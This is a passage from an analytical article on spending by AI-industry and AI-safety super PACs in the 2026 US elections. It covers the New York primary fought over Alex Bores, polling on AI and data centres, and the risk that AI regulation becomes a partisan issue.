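The spending totals are not directly comparable. Federal filings in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* show that Public First's two party committees spent about $26 million for or against particular candidates. Some of the other $37 million went through other committees, and some probably paid for AI advertising that contained no appeal to vote for a candidate.

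Companies also spent on state elections. By August, more than $20 million had gone into these races, mostly from Meta and Google, according to a watchdog's count reported in the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). This spending could matter as much as the spending on Congress, because states have passed most of the laws that the industry wants to override.

### Why win rates don't measure influence

A super PAC could report a perfect record by backing only candidates who were certain to win, however little it spent on them. Leading the Future did this to a lesser degree. Many of its candidates had safe seats and little record on AI. Its first three winners, in Texas and North Carolina, were in Republican seats where the general election was all but decided, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). It then backed candidates in three other reliably Republican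 districts, and Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* notes that Trump had already endorsed two of the three.

Spending in safe seats can be reasonable. The primary effectively decides who represents the district, and advertising can have more effect there because fewer people vote. But the money changed the result only where the candidate would otherwise have lost, and a list of winners doesn't show how often that happened.

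The network did badly when it took a bigger risk. Two committees linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. Aaron Flint also lost in Montana, in one of those reliably Republican districts.

Some of the winners may disappoint the network too. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its top beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails" on AI. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's incoming governor, who then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

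The industry's spending is still worth taking seriously. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a non-partisan watchdog, expects it to pay off once the new Congress meets, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The industry mostly needs to stop bills, which is easier than passing them. Win rates also don't count legislators who decide not to propose an AI bill because they fear an $8 million campaign against them.

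Public First's 59 per cent is also a poor guide. More than half of its committees' $26 million went to one candidate who lost, and they spent most of the rest in a year when Democrats were gaining almost everywhere. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran, as The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out. A Democrat who supported AI rules and won in November might have won without mentioning them.

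### The New York primary

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, when he was far behind the leading candidates, according to Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*. Bores used the attention to present himself as the candidate the industry feared. Leading the Future then spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, includes other pro-safety super PACs and puts the support for Bores at $19 million.

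Micah Lasher won the June primary with 39 per cent of the vote, and Bores came second. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. So Leading the Future's spending can't fully explain the result.

It also gained little on policy. Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same rules as Bores. He told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

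Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks both networks mainly wanted to show other politicians what they would do: Leading the Future would attack anyone who regulated AI without consulting the industry, and Public First would defend them. A state legislator considering a bill like the RAISE Act could find the race frightening because of the attack or reassuring because of the size of the defence.

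The attack also cost the super PAC donations. OpenAI employees protested so strongly afterwards that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October, Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again, and Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Public First had a good reason to defend Bores, since other legislators would have noticed if nobody had defended the industry's first target. He also knows how to draft an AI law, and Lasher may be less likely to write one. But the $15 million Public First spent is harder to justify. It was nearly twice what the attackers spent, in a race where the winner agreed with most of what Public First wanted, and about twice what its Republican committee spent supporting eight candidates.

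### Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel

Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws did win House seats. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, will represent San Francisco. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. His victory shows that a Democrat can regulate AI companies and still win higher office in the companies' home city, but it can't show what swing voters think, because San Francisco was almost certain to elect a Democrat.

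Manny Rutinel's win in Colorado's 8th district is better evidence, because he made his work on state AI laws central to his campaign and took the seat from a Republican, Gabe Evans. But the national swing also favoured him, and nobody can tell how many votes his work on AI laws added. Public First's Democratic committee reported spending $599,445 against Evans and nothing directly for Rutinel.

That money may have been well spent, but it also helped Democrats take a seat from a Republican. Republicans can now cite Colorado as evidence against the claim that Public First belongs to neither party.

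### Did unions back the same candidates?

Press accounts of the Bores, Wiener and Rutinel campaigns concentrate on AI money and don't establish whether unions and safety groups preferred the same candidates. Federal spending reports don't help much either, because they omit endorsements that cost nothing. Two other races show that the interests of unions and safety groups can coincide or conflict.

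In Pennsylvania, Public First spent $263,250 supporting Bob Brooks, a Democrat who had led the state's firefighters' union. Brooks won, partly by campaigning on unease about data centres. In Nebraska, Public First spent $262,625 helping the Republican senator Pete Ricketts in his primary. In November, Ricketts defeated Dan Osborn, an independent and former union leader, as Hubbard reported in *Pete Ricketts wins Nebraska 2026 Senate election, CBS News projects*. A union member who had volunteered for Osborn would not be pleased to learn that an AI safety group had helped Ricketts, even if it spent the money months earlier, in the primary.

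Conflicts like this are hard to avoid. A union judges candidates on wages, pensions and the right to organise, and may care about AI as well. A safety group that wants Republican votes has to support some people whom unions have good reasons to oppose. The group can at least phone the state union federation before it spends anything, so that its union allies don't learn of its plans from a campaign leaflet.

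### Anger about data centres is not fear of losing control

By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would harm society more than help it, according to the NBC exit poll. In an NBC News poll in March, 57 per cent had said AI's risks outweighed its benefits. The questions differed, so these figures can't show exactly how much opinion moved.

AI also seems to have become more important to voters. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, surveyed more than 6,000 people earlier in the year and found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue, but only to 29th out of 39. By November, more than half of voters told NBC that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. In a Wall Street Journal poll, 56 per cent of voters called data centres a key issue.

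A voter whose electricity bill has doubled could say yes to either question without having thought about superintelligence. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same day. In a survey by the campaign group Make the Road Action, more than 77 per cent of respondents in north-eastern Pennsylvania were worried about the growth of data centres, especially because of their bills. Two of the group's organisers write in *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, that voters in both parties also brought up job losses and immigration officers' use of surveillance technology.

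Legislators can satisfy most of these people without making advanced AI any safer. For example, they can require a technology company to pay for its own power stations, and the company can still train the same model with the same weak controls.

Carson blurred this distinction after the election. He told Politico that AI safety's appeal to voters would force both parties to be critical of technology in 2028, and that Graham's defeat shows "being pro-data center can't help you" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Her defeat may well show that, but it doesn't show that South Carolina wants the government to test AI models for signs that they would resist being switched off. An advocate who makes that claim to a senator will have trouble defending it when the senator's staff read the poll questions.

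Some campaigns did raise fears of catastrophe. Jon Ossoff, the Democratic senator from Georgia, used his victory speech to accuse "tech titans" of building bunkers while they warn that their own AI could cause human extinction. The speech brought the risk of extinction to a large audience, but presented it as a complaint about rich people. Voters who like that complaint might not want the laws that would address the danger.

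### Is support still even across the parties?

In late 2025 and early 2026, the size of the gap between the parties depended on what pollsters asked:

| Poll | Question | Gap between parties |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, November 2025 | More concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life | Almost none |
| AFL-CIO, April 2026 | Transparency, human oversight and a say for workers | 3 to 6 points |
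| FLI, February 2026 | AI that serves people, with human control, or fast progress with light rules | 16 points, between Harris and Trump voters |
| Annenberg | Worried about losing work or hours to AI (employed people) | 18 points |

Republicans were about as uneasy as Democrats but less worried about their own jobs, and answers to FLI's question suggest they were somewhat less keen on strict rules. Most still did not oppose them, since 73 per cent of Trump voters chose FLI's cautious option. Gold cites a Gallup survey from September 2025 in which 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep safety and security rules for AI, even if that slowed progress. A majority that large must include many Republicans.

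In FLI's poll, 9 per cent of respondents disagreed with a prohibition on superintelligence. Even if all of them had voted for Trump, they would be only about a fifth of his voters. The bigger risk comes from the quarter of respondents who weren't sure, because people without an opinion often take one from a politician they trust.

These polls were all taken before two events that could have widened the gap. In September, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax. Democrats then won Congress while campaigning against technology donors who had mostly supported Republicans. Greg Casar promised to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and the Democratic senator Ed Markey promised to send the companies a large number of subpoenas. Republican voters who come to see AI regulation as the Democrats' way of punishing Trump's friends will have a reason to oppose it that has nothing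 to do with AI. Republicans and Democrats held fairly similar views on climate change in the late 1990s, but were widely split ten years later.

Some Republicans drew the opposite conclusion from the election. The lobbyist Greta Joynes told Politico that her party's talk of beating China "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Donalds and Ron DeSantis both favour state rules on AI, and Republican candidates who want to win back suburban seats in 2028 may copy them.

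The exit poll's two-thirds majority is for all voters combined, so it can't show which of these is happening. Unease about AI probably still crosses party lines. Support for regulation already differed between the parties before the election, and an advocate shouldn't tell a Republican legislator that both parties now support it equally.

### What became of Public First's Republicans

Public First made a serious effort to help Republicans. Excluding spending on Bores, its two committees spent about $7 million supporting Republicans and less than $3 million supporting Democrats, according to the filings in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* and its Democratic counterpart.

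Several of these Republicans lost, and Public First did better with its Democrats. Its worst investment on this side may have been in Florida's 25th district, where it spent about $1.6 million on the Republican primary. Roughly half of that supported Scott Singer and half attacked his rival Daniel Franzese. Singer won the nomination but lost in November to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom the industry group Leading the Future had supported. Moskowitz benefited from a Democratic wave that many people described as a revolt against the industry.

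Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either network lost, but the tally covers only the closest races and leaves out the safe seats that Leading the Future's Republicans won comfortably. Ricketts, whom Public First backed, won in Nebraska.

A wave like this makes cross-party work harder because it unseats Republicans in competitive districts, who have to care what Democrats and independents think of AI. Most of the Republicans who remain hold safe seats and are more afraid of a primary challenger endorsed by Trump than of a Democratic opponent. National anger about AI puts pressure on them only if Republican primary voters share it.

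That is a reason for safety groups to keep spending on Republican primaries, even after a year of poor results. Any AI law still needs Republican votes in the Senate. Doug Fiefia's victory in Utah, after the White House opposed his AI bill, suggests that at least some Republican primary voters don't mind a candidate who wants rules. Public First also supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. Other Republicans can more easily support a bill like hers than one written by Casar.

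### A British warning about relying on one party

The Conservative Environment Network was founded by party insiders and asks MPs only to support broad environmental principles. At its peak, it included about 37 per cent of the parliamentary party, according to lgonza. It fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 at the 2024 election.

The network lost nearly two-thirds of its MPs because voters removed them over other issues, and the MPs who remained were in opposition. It had not become less persuasive, since its 49 MPs were about 40 per cent of the 121 Conservatives elected that year, slightly more than its share at the peak.

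An American group that had recruited only Democrats would look very successful in December 2026, with committee chairs among its friends. But it would still need Trump's signature on any bill, and one bad election could put it in the network's position.

Not every organisation has to recruit from all parties. A Conservative MP may trust a Conservative environmental group more than Greenpeace, and the Humans First experience suggests that left and right recruit better separately. It is safer to have a separate group in each party, all supporting the same request. Public First's two committees are set up this way, though most of the money went to one Democrat.

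Guardrails Alliance, a pro-regulation super PAC that launched in June, tried to punish the industry's allies in both parties. It spent more than $1 million against Flint in Montana and Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in California, and both lost. Gomez lost to a fellow Democrat, Angela Gonzalez-Torres, so his defeat did not lose the party a seat. The group can cite that race when Republicans call it a Democratic front, though its answer would be stronger if it also helped a Republican to win.

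### Does Anthropic's money compromise the safety side?

In his victory speech, Lasher treated the two networks as two companies trying to buy the same seat. Molly White, a researcher who tracks technology money in politics, told Michigan Public in *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that their fight mirrors the competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. Critics quoted on White's tracker, in Citation Needed's *Public First*, think Anthropic is pushing for policies that would help its business.

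The usual reply is that Anthropic's donations didn't pay for the campaign advertisements. The company has supplied half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, the network's non-profit parent, but Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own, and several employees each gave hundreds of thousands of dollars.

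This reply is accurate but weaker than it sounds. If Anthropic pays for a group's public education work, the group can spend other donors' money on elections. About four-fifths of what Public First's two party committees had raised by the end of September came from Public First Action, which doesn't have to name its donors. Voters therefore can't find out who paid for the advertisements supporting Bores, though it may not have been Anthropic.

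A better reply is that somebody had to counter Leading the Future, which had announced $140 million in commitments and a plan to make an example of legislators who regulate AI. Few people who worry about AI risk have that much money unless they earned it from technology. Anthropic also supports rules that would bind Anthropic, which counts in its favour even if a careful company finds such rules easier to meet.

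The money should most worry people who want something Anthropic doesn't. A network that depends on the company and its staff will find it awkward to support a candidate who wants to stop Anthropic from training its next model. Outsiders can check this by looking for a candidate or bill that Public First supports and Anthropic opposes. Until there is one, groups that want a ban, such as ControlAI, have good reason to keep their finances separate and to explain how their funding differs before a legislator asks.

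### Signs that the issue is becoming partisan

The simplest way to check whether the issue is becoming partisan is to ask the same poll question every few months and compare the parties. FLI's question about human control, which showed a 16-point gap between them, could serve as a baseline. If Republican support falls while Democratic support rises, people are starting to follow their parties. If support falls in both parties, the campaign has a problem other than partisanship.

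A poll can also test the effect of a politician's name. Half the respondents read that Bernie Sanders proposes independent tests for AI models, and the other half read that Josh Hawley does. If voters care about the tests themselves, the two halves should give similar answers. If Republicans like the proposal only when it is Hawley's, the campaign needs more Republican sponsors and should probably stop putting Sanders on its leaflets in Republican districts.

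Votes in state legislatures may give an earlier warning, because politicians can change sides before their voters do. The Illinois House passed its AI safety law by 110 to 0 in May 2026. If Republicans in another state vote against a nearly identical bill in 2027, the campaign should find out whether they dislike something in the bill or have begun to see AI safety as a Democratic cause.

Advocates who brief legislators can notice smaller signs that the issue is becoming tied to one party. ControlAI's adviser found that British politicians' backgrounds mattered more than their party. That would no longer be true if one party's members stopped answering emails, or agreed with everything in a meeting and then asked not to be named. Another bad sign would be if a Republican who used to ask how the tests would work now asks who is paying for the campaign.

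A campaign should also avoid partisan language. After the midterms, the founder of Guardrails Alliance, Shaunna Thomas, called siding with the technology industry an "absolute catastrophe" and said it was what "the Trump administration and Republicans did". That may be a fair account of the election, but it won't make Republican readers feel welcome to help. A campaign is itself making the issue partisan if its press releases read like one party's, or if nearly all its new volunteers and donors belong to that party.

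The most serious sign that the issue is becoming tied to one party would be Republicans losing primaries because they support AI rules. Fiefia, who supports such rules, won his primary by 39 points. If candidates like him start to lose to opponents who accuse them of siding with Democrats, other Republicans will notice quickly, and private briefings will do little to reassure them.
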